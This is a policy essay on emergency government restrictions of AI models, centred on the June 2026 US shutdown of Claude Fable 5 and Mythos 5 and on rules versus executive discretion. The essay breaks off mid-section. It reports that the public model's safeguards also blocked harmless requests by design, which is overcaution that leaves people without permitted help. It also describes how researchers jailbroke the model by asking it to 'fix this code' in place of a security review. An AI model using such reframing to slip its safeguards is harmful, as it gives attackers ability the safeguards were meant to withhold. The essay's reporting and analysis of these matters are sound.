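# Rule-Based Triggers and Executive Discretion in Emergency Restrictions on AI Models

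## What an emergency restriction on an AI model is

An emergency restriction on an AI model is a government order that quickly limits, suspends or ends access to the model because of an urgent danger. Unlike licensing or testing before release, it usually applies to a model that people are already using. In January 2026 Indonesia became the first country to block Grok, xAI's chatbot, amid a surge of sexualised images that users had made with it, and Malaysia did the same a day later (Channels TV, 2026). In June 2026 a US export control order led Anthropic to switch off two of its Claude models for every customer (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). By early December three bills in the US Congress, one still a discussion draft, would let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and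 Ford, 2026).

Anyone who drafts an emergency power to restrict AI models must choose how much of the decision to settle in advance and how much to leave to officials at the time. The main tool for settling it in advance is a trigger, a condition written beforehand that, when met, permits or requires a restriction. But which orders a government can enforce depends first on where the model runs.

### How a model reaches its users

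The core of a model is its weights, which the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) defines as the parameters that determine how the model generates outputs. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model.

Most leading commercial models are hosted, meaning the weights stay on servers the provider controls. Users send requests over the internet, either through an app or through an interface that lets other software call the model. Some providers also let customers fine-tune a model (train it further for their own purposes) without giving them the weights. Because all requests, including those to fine-tuned models, pass through the provider's servers, the provider can refuse a particular request, change the safeguards for everyone at once, or stop answering requests entirely. A government that can compel the provider can therefore restrict access for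 all of the provider's users.

With an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, the developer publishes the weights and users run the model on their own machines. After that, nobody can roll back all the existing copies, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, which stops many casual users, but a motivated user can still find a copy stored or posted elsewhere and strip out the safeguards by fine-tuning. Developers cannot force a fix on people who already have the old version. Some developers embed watermarks or fingerprints that help investigators trace a model's descendants but do not withdraw any copies. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes these signals as harder to sustain in open-weight models than in hosted ones.

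Michelle Lopes Maldonado concludes in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* that the useful time to intervene on open-weight models is before publication. An emergency power over models already in use applies mostly to hosted ones.

That would matter less if open-weight models were far behind closed ones. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) estimates that they lag the best closed models by 6 to 12 months, based on studies from 2024 and 2025. If the lag is still about that long, switching off a hosted model because of a dangerous skill leaves months, perhaps a year, before people can download a model with a similar skill. Whether that delay justifies switching off the model depends on what defenders can do in the meantime, such as repairing vulnerable software.

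Hosting a model does not guarantee the ability to shut it down either. Anthropic told a federal appeals court that it cannot control or shut down its models once the Pentagon has deployed them, according to Axios' *Anthropic: No "kill switch" for AI in classified settings* (2026). Theft would also remove the developer's control, since a thief with the weights could run the model anywhere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of stolen weights as of December 2025, but judged that current security may not hold against the most capable attackers.

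### From a blocked account to a full shutdown

Shutdown is the best-known measure and the bluntest. In *Deployment Corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) catalogued what a provider can do when a model turns out to be dangerous after release. They wrote for companies, but a government can order most of the same steps. The measures below come from their catalogue, with some entries merged.

| Measure | What the provider does | Who loses what |
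|---|---|---|
| Blocking an account | Refuses requests from particular users or groups | Those users lose the model |
| Throttling | Caps the number of requests or outputs in a given time | Everyone keeps the model, but heavy users get less of it |
| Disabling one capability | Filters certain outputs, or removes a function such as web browsing | Users who need that function lose it |
| Limiting access to vetted users | Serves an approved list and turns away the rest | Everyone off the list loses the model |
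| Suspension | Withdraws the model but keeps it ready to return | Everyone loses the model for a time |
| Full shutdown | Takes the model off the market, and at the extreme destroys the weights | Everyone loses the model, possibly for good |

The right restriction depends on the threat. O'Brien and colleagues suggest output filters against the spread of dangerous biological designs, and rate limits against harms that depend on volume, such as mass-produced misinformation. A provider can also combine measures, for example by throttling ordinary customers but not emergency services or energy companies.

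The Grok affair involved several of these steps in about a week. On January 9, xAI restricted image generation on the social network X to paying subscribers, though its separate Grok app still made images for anyone, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Malaysia's communications regulator had sent X and xAI two notices, found their replies insufficient, and then "temporarily" restricted Grok in the country. By January 15, xAI had barred Grok from undressing people in images. Governments ordered the national blocks, while the company took the other steps itself under pressure from regulators in several countries.

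Severe measures do more harm the more people depend on a model. O'Brien and colleagues point out that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within 16 hours of launch and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific text, within three days, before many people depended on either. Shutting down a model that other companies have built products on can break those products, and they warn that in some industries this could cause deaths or large economic losses. They therefore want providers to agree on fallback systems with critical customers well before any emergency.

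An order can also be more severe in practice than its text requires. The June 2026 order applied only to foreign nationals, but Maldonado writes that Anthropic cut off all users because it could not check their nationality in real time.

### Rules and standards

Lawyers have long distinguished rules from standards, and Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, put the distinction in economic terms. Lawmakers settle the content of a rule before anyone acts, but leave the content of a standard for a judge or official to settle afterwards. "A provider must suspend any model that has caused ten deaths" is a rule. "An official may suspend a model that poses an unreasonable danger to the public" is a standard, because nobody knows exactly what "unreasonable" covers until someone applies it to a case.

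Kaplow argues that rules usually take more effort to write, while standards take more effort to use, both for people trying to figure out what the law requires of them and for those who later apply it to what happened. People are also more likely to comply with the law when they can easily find out what it requires.

For emergency restrictions, a standard has the advantage that emergencies are rare and differ from one another, so legislators may put great effort into a rule that never applies or that misses the case that does arise. But a rule would let developers and hospitals plan. Developers constantly choose safeguards, and hospitals constantly choose suppliers, with the possibility of a shutdown in mind.

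Rules can catch some cases they should not and miss others they should catch. Critics often object to this crudeness, which Kaplow separates from the matter of timing. A rule can be detailed, with exceptions and different treatment for different cases, and an official can apply a standard very roughly. Some of the crudeness blamed on rules comes from writing simple ones. A more detailed rule takes longer to draft, and in a field that changes every few months it may be out of date sooner.

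A standard is also narrower than unlimited discretion. If a statute permits a restriction only where a model poses an "unreasonable danger", a court can ask whether the danger was unreasonable. If the statute permits a restriction whenever an official considers one necessary, the court has much less to examine. Both statutes grant executive discretion, meaning the power to restrict a model on an official's own judgement of danger, without a specific condition fixed in advance.

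### Four questions for any design

The drafters of an emergency power have four questions to answer, and they can answer each one strictly or loosely. People tend to argue as though the whole law had to be either strict or flexible.

The drafters may give the power to restrict a model to a minister, an agency or a court. The people with the technical knowledge may not have that power. In the United States, for example, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, evaluates models but cannot restrict them.

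Emergency restrictions differ in the evidence officials need, which might be a test result, a recorded incident or an intelligence report, and in whether officials must put their reasons in writing.

*What follows?* The drafters can attach one fixed measure to each kind of danger, or let officials choose from the whole range.

An emergency restriction may expire on a set date, or it may end when the company proves it has fixed the problem, a court strikes the restriction down, or the official who imposed it withdraws it.

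The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order emergency measures, mixes rules and standards. It names the decision-maker and lists the kinds of incident that count, which is fairly rule-like, although one listed item, a "loss-of-control scenario", leaves room for interpretation. The Secretary may order whatever action is "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, which is a standard. The company has deadlines for an appeal, but the order has no expiry date.

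### Kinds of trigger and threshold

Officials may act only once a permissive trigger is met, and they may still choose not to. A mandatory trigger requires them to act once it is met. The trigger in the Kill Switch bill is permissive, since the Secretary "may" issue an order after a listed incident. A permissive trigger guards against an official who wants to act without good cause, but not against one who fails to act when the trigger is met. A mandatory trigger addresses that failure, but it also prevents officials from sparing a harmless model that meets the condition.

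Providers can go further by automating the response, so that their systems impose a restriction without waiting for a person to decide. O'Brien and colleagues see a case for this when a failure spreads quickly. They would also keep manual controls for dangers that the thresholds miss and decisions that need careful thought.

One kind of condition is a capability threshold, which depends on what a model can do in tests, such as breaking into a well-defended computer network without human help. Several AI developers already use such thresholds in their safety policies as if-then commitments, under which the company takes certain precautions if a model reaches a certain level of ability. A capability threshold can trigger a restriction before anyone is harmed, but its weakness is that it relies on tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark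 results alone do not reliably predict what a model will do in the world.

An incident threshold depends on something that has already happened. In the U.S. House bill, one such threshold is met when an AI system's unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. Deaths and damage are easier to verify than a dangerous ability, but the threshold is met only after the harm has occurred, and investigators may still struggle to show that the model caused it.

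A scope threshold, by contrast, is a test of size that determines which models or companies a law covers. The same bill covers systems whose training computation would cost more than $100 million, and companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue from them. Neither figure is evidence of danger, so the bill can cover a harmless model from a large company while leaving out a dangerous one from a small company.

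### The two errors

Officials working from incomplete evidence can restrict a safe model or leave a dangerous one running. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a broader "evidence dilemma," in which policymakers who act before the science is clear risk useless or unnecessary regulation, while those who wait risk serious harm.

With the same evidence, a stricter test for acting means fewer wrongful restrictions but more missed dangers. The right balance depends partly on which mistakes a government can undo. It can lift a suspension within days but cannot reverse a pandemic or the destruction of a power grid, which is a reason to tolerate some wrongful restrictions if they are short. Short restrictions still do harm, though. Maldonado reports that British lawmakers noted hospitals, companies and researchers were using Claude Fable 5 when it became unavailable. She expects cautious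 buyers to respond by splitting their work among suppliers or keeping the most capable American models out of critical operations.

Even when the danger is real, a restriction can also be useless if models the order does not cover have the same ability. Maldonado would require the government to show, before it restricts a closed American model, that open-weight or foreign systems do not already have the ability. That should be fairly easy to show for a model well ahead of its rivals, but for one with close competitors it could take longer than an emergency allows.

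There are three main positions on how to manage these risks. Supporters of predefined triggers want the conditions for a restriction written down before an emergency. Supporters of executive discretion want officials to judge each danger as it appears. A third camp favours a bounded power, which is discretion limited by a legal test, a written finding, outside review and an expiry date. The camps disagree about whether triggers would fire in the right cases, how quickly each arrangement lets a government act, how easily a government could use it to retaliate against a company it dislikes, and whether the companies and the public would have good reason to regard it as legitimate.

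## The June 2026 shutdown of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government explicitly limited the release of a leading AI model for the first time, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). Officials acted without a published trigger, and the order had no expiry date. Much of the public information about the case comes from anonymous officials, people close to Anthropic and the company's own posts. These sources agree on the outline but disagree on several of the most important facts.

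### Testing and launch

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a few organisations in Project Glasswing, a programme in which trusted partners use the model to find and fix software flaws. Fable 5, the public version, relied partly on classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it set them to block many harmless requests too, as a safety margin.

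In the weeks before launch, Anthropic worked with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers, who spent thousands of hours in total trying to jailbreak Fable 5, meaning to get past its safeguards through prompting. None of them found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of forbidden abilities at once. Anthropic warned at launch that someone would probably find one eventually.

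Accounts differ on whether the government approved the release. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic said the company had notified the government several times and the government had not objected. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), Anthropic claimed that the government had explicitly approved the release. The company did not need approval, since the executive order President Trump signed on June 2 only set up a voluntary process for reviewing models before release. Anthropic launched both models on June 9.

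### How Amazon's findings reached the White House

Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors, and its researchers were testing Fable 5 within days. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read their unpublished paper at Anthropic's request and described it in the firm's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave Fable 5 open-source code with known flaws and new code with planted flaws. It refused to review the code for security issues, but complied when they asked it to "fix this code". They then turned the output into scripts that tested the repairs, which took several manual steps. Kahn (2026) points out in *Fix this code* that a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so an attacker could use the same request to find flaws to exploit.

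Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the jailbreak, according to Herrera and Nolan. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised it with White House officials during a scheduled call about something else. They suggested he tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did the same day, adding that the hacking abilities of all the leading models worried him. In Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), a person familiar with Amazon's discussions said instead that Amazon was answering a government request for feedback. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether the White House had also asked for the tests. Axios reported that at least five other companies called officials on Thursday evening and the next morning.

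### Friday, June 12

Bessent met with the White House chief of staff and other senior officials on Friday morning, and they then tried to reach Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Officials told Politico that Anthropic had said he was at a wellness retreat, which the company calls false. A person close to Anthropic said officials first asked for him around noon and reached him by phone within 75 minutes. He took part in three calls.

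The two sides describe that afternoon differently. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 pm Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without details. An official said the administration had spent hours, starting early on Friday, trying to get the company to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. Some later accounts treat the 90 minutes as the deadline for complying with the export order. If the Anthropic source is right, the 90 minutes ended at about 2:30 pm, nearly three hours before the letter containing the order arrived.

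Anthropic received the letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 pm. It was an is-informed letter, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, uses to impose a licence requirement on one company immediately, without public rulemaking. According to the text quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report, Anthropic needed a licence "until further notice" before providing either model to any destination abroad or to any foreign person anywhere. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company failed to comply.

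Reporters who saw the letter disagree about whether it gave a reason. Reuters reported, in a story carried by Dawn as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), that Lutnick acted because officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Bloomberg reported that he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. The legal grounds listed in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) help explain the difference. Lutnick cited one power over emerging technologies essential to national security and another over items at unacceptable risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence. He apparently named a type of danger without giving facts showing that these models posed it. There is a separate dispute over whether export law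 covers remote use of a model.

### Why a ban on foreigners became a ban on everyone

Under US export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". Anthropic therefore could not comply just by blocking connections from abroad. It would have needed a licence to serve a Canadian living in Chicago, or to let its own foreign employees work on the models.

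The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not check nationalities that fast, so it suspended both models for everyone. The same problem probably applied to Mythos 5's selected customers, many of which are likely to employ foreigners. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The script got its last reply just before 9:58 pm Eastern time and an error a minute later. Anthropic's other models stayed online.

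### The talks and the return

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday, June 14, and met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday. By Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse, according to Herrera and Nolan. Reporters wrote at the time that officials wanted safeguards nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible with current methods. Two days later Politico reported that the sides were working on a deal, including a joint framework for judging which jailbreaks are dangerous.

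On June 26 Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) first reported. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) instead describes the recipients as a small group of American cybersecurity firms. His letter lifted the licence requirement for organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick could change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 stayed offline, although it had stronger safeguards than Mythos 5.

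Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models in a third letter, dated June 30. Reuters saw a copy, and Sobhan lists what Anthropic had agreed to do:

- detect and address security risks proactively;
- cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models;
- report malicious activity to the government.

The department could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed. On the same day, Anthropic published a longer set of promises, including early government access to important new models and their safeguards, computing power for government research, and advance copies of its threat reports. It also announced a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags harmless coding requests more often, and it passes blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8.

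Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. Counts of the shutdown's length vary with the end date used. Baran (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, counts 18 days to the withdrawal of the export controls, while Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* counts 19 to the return of service. Mythos 5 no longer needed an export licence, but Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on giving more partners access in the United States and abroad.

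### Where the accounts conflict

| Disputed fact | The administration's side | Anthropic's side |
|---|---|---|
| How serious was the jailbreak? | Officials told Fox Business that it opened the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. | It was narrow and allowed only routine defensive work. |
| Did Anthropic refuse to fix it? | David Sacks, an adviser to the president, wrote that Amodei refused to fix the flaw or pull the model. | The company never refused a fix, and officials gave it no details on the first call. |
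| What evidence did officials have? | A White House official told Politico that the National Security Agency had reviewed Amazon's findings. | Officials gave the company only spoken evidence of one possible jailbreak. |
| Could rival models do the same? | An official told Axios that other models did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. | Several weaker models found the same flaws. |

Moussouris supports Anthropic's view of how serious the jailbreak was. She argues that the prompts were ordinary defensive requests and that the model's answers did not amount to a bypass. She appears to be the only outside expert to have read the paper, and she read it because Anthropic asked her to. On June 12 Anthropic wrote of a few "previously known, minor vulnerabilities", but by June 30 it acknowledged that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. This is still far less than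 the ability that made Mythos alarming, which Kahn describes as finding several flaws and chaining them into a complete attack without help. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full abilities, but gives no technical details.

Moussouris also predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour, and that trying would make the model worse for defenders. Anthropic blocked the technique almost completely, but the model then refused more requests during ordinary debugging, which suggests she was right about the effect on defenders.

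The dispute over whether Anthropic refused a fix may stem partly from different ideas of what counted as a fix. Officials told Politico that Amodei asked for more time and information but would not commit to pulling the model. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the company's first position was that "this is not a real issue" and that it would do nothing. An executive who thinks a jailbreak is harmless can refuse to withdraw a model but still be willing to repair it. Officials who wanted the model offline that afternoon would have seen little difference between that position and refusing any fix. If the government demanded only a takedown, as people close to Anthropic say, the company never had the chance to offer a repair instead.

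Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, later defended the evidence before Congress. According to S&P Global, he said "it wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When a lawmaker pressed him on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said such assessments were the job of CAISI, the Commerce Department's model evaluators. Anthropic reports that CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic is the only source cited here for that view, and CAISI could hold it and still have found a dangerous gap. But the view is awkward for a government that had shut the model down over those safeguards. Lutnick's letter also arrived about a day after Jassy's call to Bessent, which leaves doubts about how thorough the evaluation was.

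Anthropic has published the most detail about rival models. In its tests, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all identified the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5 did in Amazon's report. Every model it tried, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but outside researchers with the report could check it. The official quoted by Axios, however, was comparing Mythos with other models overall. It would matter little that weaker models could match Fable 5 on these tasks if people could extend the jailbreak to reach the rest of Mythos's abilities. If they could not, attackers could still get almost everything the shutdown removed by using other models.

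Suspected Chinese access to Mythos may have been a second reason for the order. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said that officials acted partly because they suspected a China-linked group had used the model. Some weeks earlier, the administration had objected to Mythos access for a global telecommunications company that it believed had Chinese ties. The White House says it threatened export controls then, but a source close to Anthropic told Axios that Anthropic cut off access without such a threat. News accounts identified the telecommunications company as SK Telecom of South Korea, which said there was no basis for linking it to China. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out.

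Anthropic says officials never raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak and the controls. But a concern about Chinese access would fit the letter's reference to foreign military intelligence at least as well as the jailbreak does. It would also help explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which Anthropic had never offered to the public. However, Sacks presented the jailbreak as the reason for the controls, and officials may have included Mythos 5 only because it is the same underlying model as Fable 5.

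### The cost to users and defenders

Fable 5 had been out for only about three days, which limited how much anyone could have built on it, but some companies had moved quickly. Legion LegalTech, a startup whose software drafts and manages legal cases, was already integrating the model into its products and employed developers in Canada. It sued the government, claiming that each day of the order disrupted its product and operations, according to Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic’s Fable*. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of the total cost to users.

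The loss of Mythos 5 affected fewer organisations but may have mattered more, because they were using it to repair software. American partners on the approved list waited two weeks to regain access, and foreign partners waited longer. A critic quoted in The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) argued that the order kept the models from foreign governments just when allies should have been using them for cyber defence. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's power to cut off access a "kill switch" and saw it as a reason for Europe to secure its own AI.

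Security professionals made a similar case in an open letter to Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, organised by Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook. Reuters counted more than 80 signers on the first day, and the Atlantic Council later counted more than 100. The signers, who included staff from Nvidia, Adobe, Google and Sophos, wrote that Mythos-class models were very good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks". They also wrote that it was dangerous to take the best tools from defenders while adversaries were advancing quickly.

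According to Moussouris, her fellow signers had not read Amazon's paper, so their letter is weak evidence about the jailbreak. It is better evidence that professional network defenders expected to be worse off without these models.

### What nobody outside can check

On June 18, four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick for the technical evaluations behind the order, the date on which officials first raised concerns with Anthropic, and the criteria for restoring access. Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), which contains their questions, covers most of what is still not public. A court might have forced the disclosure of some of it, but Legion dropped its suit once access returned, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* notes.

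The most important missing document is the National Security Agency's assessment. Anthropic's complaint that the response was disproportionate is strong if the agency only confirmed that Amazon's prompts worked, but the officials' urgency makes much more sense if it found a way to get from those prompts to Mythos's more dangerous abilities. The findings of the five other companies could matter for the same reason, since the companies may have repeated Amazon's test or discovered something worse.

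There is also no public transcript of the Friday calls, so the only accounts of whether Amodei refused a repair or only a takedown come from people with a stake in the answer. BIS has published neither the assessment behind the order nor the one behind its withdrawal, both of which addressed the risk that the models would reach foreign military intelligence. Without them, outsiders cannot tell how much suspected Chinese access mattered, or whether the new classifier, Anthropic's promises or something else persuaded officials to let Fable 5 return.

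## The case for executive discretion

Officials who defended the Fable 5 order described it as a last resort. David Sacks wrote the next day that the administration had acted "reluctantly", after asking Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). He also wrote that the administration wanted to lift the controls once the company patched the flaw. If he is right, discretion made the response milder, because officials could ask Anthropic to act before ordering it to, and could promise to withdraw the order once the danger passed. But Anthropic denies refusing a fix, and Sacks's account is at least partly second-hand, since he wrote that he was relying on conversations with people inside and outside government.

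After the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown and better regulation, President Trump posted on September 14 that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" and that the government already has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies (Scribner, 2026, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*). Rozen (2026), in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, read the post as a sign that he would not sign a bill setting new rules.

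Trump made one claim about the law and another about himself. Existing law may well be broad enough to stop a dangerous model, but one president's qualities don't justify leaving the power unlimited for the next. Shakeel Hashim made this point months earlier in Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, predicting that Trump's supporters would like this much executive discretion far less if Democrats won in 2028.

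### Locke, Posner and Vermeule

The classic defence of discretion is in John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). Locke argues that lawmakers cannot foresee everything, so whoever holds executive power must be free to act for the good of society where the law gives no direction. He calls this power to act "according to discretion, for the public good", without legal authority "and sometimes even against it", prerogative. In his example, a house is burning and someone may have to pull down an innocent neighbour's house to stop the fire from spreading, which a strict application of property law would forbid.

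Locke also said the executive may fill the gap only "till the legislative can conveniently be assembled to provide for it", a limit his modern admirers can overlook. That would allow a restriction in the first days of a danger, but it gives much less support to an official who keeps using the power for months while Congress is sitting. Locke warned too that good rulers can endanger liberty, because worse successors treat those rulers' actions as precedent.

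The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule made the leading modern case for executive discretion in *Terror in the Balance* (2007), a book about security and civil liberties. It opens by describing what usually happens: "When national emergencies strike, the executive acts, Congress acquiesces, and courts defer." Posner and Vermeule think this is also what should happen. The Volokh Conspiracy's *How Much Deference Should the President Get in Times of Crisis?* summarises their reasons. They argue that the executive knows more about national security than legislators or judges do and can act faster, and that legislators and judges who try to correct its mistakes will not, on average, make things better.

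The last of these reasons matters most, because if judges could usually improve on the executive's decisions, a court could correct an emergency order afterwards, even if judges were too slow and inexpert to issue it themselves. Posner and Vermeule would have judges uphold any emergency measure that has a rational basis, a test that almost any order would pass. Fisher (2007), in *Presumptive Validity of Executive Emergency Action?*, agrees with their description of the usual pattern but is less confident in their defence of it.

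In a later essay, *Deference to the Executive in the United States After September 11* (Posner, 2012), Posner addresses the main reply to the case for discretion and credits the legal scholar Stephen Holmes with its most powerful version. Holmes argues that an executive bound by rules makes better choices in a crisis than one that is not. As Posner presents it, the argument draws on the hospital emergency room, where staff follow a written protocol because people who are rushed and frightened skip steps.

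June 12 seems to be the kind of situation Holmes had in mind, because officials had a disputed test result and about a day to respond to it. A protocol might have required them to check whether rival models could do the same things, and to give the company the technical details, before they sent the letter. But hospitals can write good protocols because they treat thousands of heart attacks, while the US government had never before restricted a leading AI model in this way. With so little experience, the government can more easily specify the steps officials should take than the decision they should reach. Holmes's reply therefore supports fixed procedures more strongly than it supports mandatory triggers.

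In a critical review of the book for the Brennan Center, Aziz Huq lists three further criticisms that Posner and Vermeule reject: that panic drives emergency measures, that elected majorities push the burdens onto minorities, and that each emergency leaves the executive permanently stronger. Huq finds their answers cogent but thinks many readers will finish the book uneasy. The AI record gives some support to the last criticism. In April 2026 the White House asked one company to limit its customers, and by December the National Security Agency (NSA) was considering restrictions on a whole field of research. But models became much more capable in those months, so growing danger could also explain the trend.

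### Dangers that no list foresaw

Supporters of discretion can start from Locke's point that lawmakers cannot foresee everything. Lawmakers can write triggers only for dangers they can describe. AI abilities change every few months, so some serious dangers will appear before any statute describes them. Officials therefore need the power to act on dangers that the law does not list.

Mythos is the best example for advocates of executive discretion. Trump set out on his first day in office to free AI from government constraints, but 15 months later his White House was preparing to act as a gatekeeper for the most powerful models because they could find security flaws very quickly, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Events that overtook an administration so committed to deregulation could also overtake a statute.

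But Transformer points out that researchers had warned for years that AI models would become relevant to national security and had proposed many frameworks for handling them. Legislators did not act in time, and some people in the administration dismissed the idea of regulation altogether. Officials had no trigger for hacking ability in 2026 because nobody had enacted one. The ability may have arrived sooner than they expected, but a capability threshold does not require anyone to predict when it will be reached.

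The argument for discretion is stronger for details than for broad categories. A drafter in 2025 could have listed "finds and exploits software flaws without human help" as a trigger, but would probably not have thought of a public model that refuses to look for security flaws but finds them when a user asks it to fix some code. To cover such cases, officials need open-ended grounds for acting, such as "unreasonable danger". A law that gives them those grounds can still require them to write down their reasons, defend them in court and let the order expire.

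### Intelligence that officials cannot publish

Some evidence of danger comes from spies, intercepted messages or unrepaired flaws. If the government published a trigger based on such evidence, or announced that a model had met it, rivals could learn what the government knows or where to look for the flaws. Officials must therefore be able to act on evidence they keep secret.

Suspected Chinese access to Mythos, which may have been one reason for the June order, is a possible example, but the cryptography dispute of late 2026 is a stronger one. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. A public order to stop the work would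 have shown every rival that it was worth stealing.

Officials can keep evidence from the public and still show it to a judge, though. American judges already examine classified evidence in private, including in the special court that approves foreign intelligence surveillance. An official could give such a court a sealed finding without exposing a source. Posner and Vermeule might answer that judges cannot assess a technical evaluation of an AI model, and many could not without help. But a judge could still check that the evaluation exists, concerns the right model and supports the measure officials chose.

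Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to correct. A company cannot rebut a suspicion or close a gap that it has not heard about, and Anthropic says it was in this position over Chinese access. The need for secrecy justifies sealed reasons and closed hearings, but it justifies unlimited discretion only if one also accepts Posner and Vermeule's view that outside review does not improve decisions.

### Developers who stay just under a known line

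A published threshold shows companies exactly what to avoid. They lose money when they cross it, and they may be able to adjust a model so that it falls just below the threshold but remains almost as dangerous. Supporters of discretion conclude that officials should keep the threshold secret or be free to restrict models that fall below it.

Companies have designed products to stay just outside fixed limits. After BIS restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, Nvidia designed the A800, a version of its A100 chip with connections to other chips slow enough to fall outside the rule. BIS took a year to close the gap. Companies may also try to influence where a limit is set. Vice President JD Vance said that AI companies "begging the government to regulate them" felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse", according to AP's *What President Trump says is enough to contain rogue AI*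 (2026).

How much it matters that developers can keep models just under a threshold depends on what the threshold measures. If a developer weakens a model's hacking ability to get under an accurate test of hacking, the rule has worked. The problem arises when a model can avoid triggering the rule and still be dangerous. A company can easily train a dangerous model for slightly less than a cost threshold, or train a model on questions similar to those in a public test. If the threshold is ten deaths, a company cannot tune a model to cause only nine, although it might hide some of the deaths.

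Officials can deal with much of this without unlimited discretion. They can publish the level of ability that counts as dangerous but keep the test questions secret and change them often, as examiners do. A statute could also let them treat deliberate evasion as crossing the threshold. But if the threshold itself is secret, honest companies cannot tell how to stay below it. The executive order of June 2 provided for benchmarks to identify advanced models for voluntary review, but by late June the government had not released the procedures, standards or definitions, according to HSF Kramer (2026), a law firm.

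Companies can also try to influence an official's judgement. Nothing public suggests Amazon acted in bad faith when its chief executive called the Treasury Secretary in June. But a company that wanted to hurt a rival could make the same kind of call, and outsiders would have trouble telling whether it was made in good faith.

### One person who can act within hours

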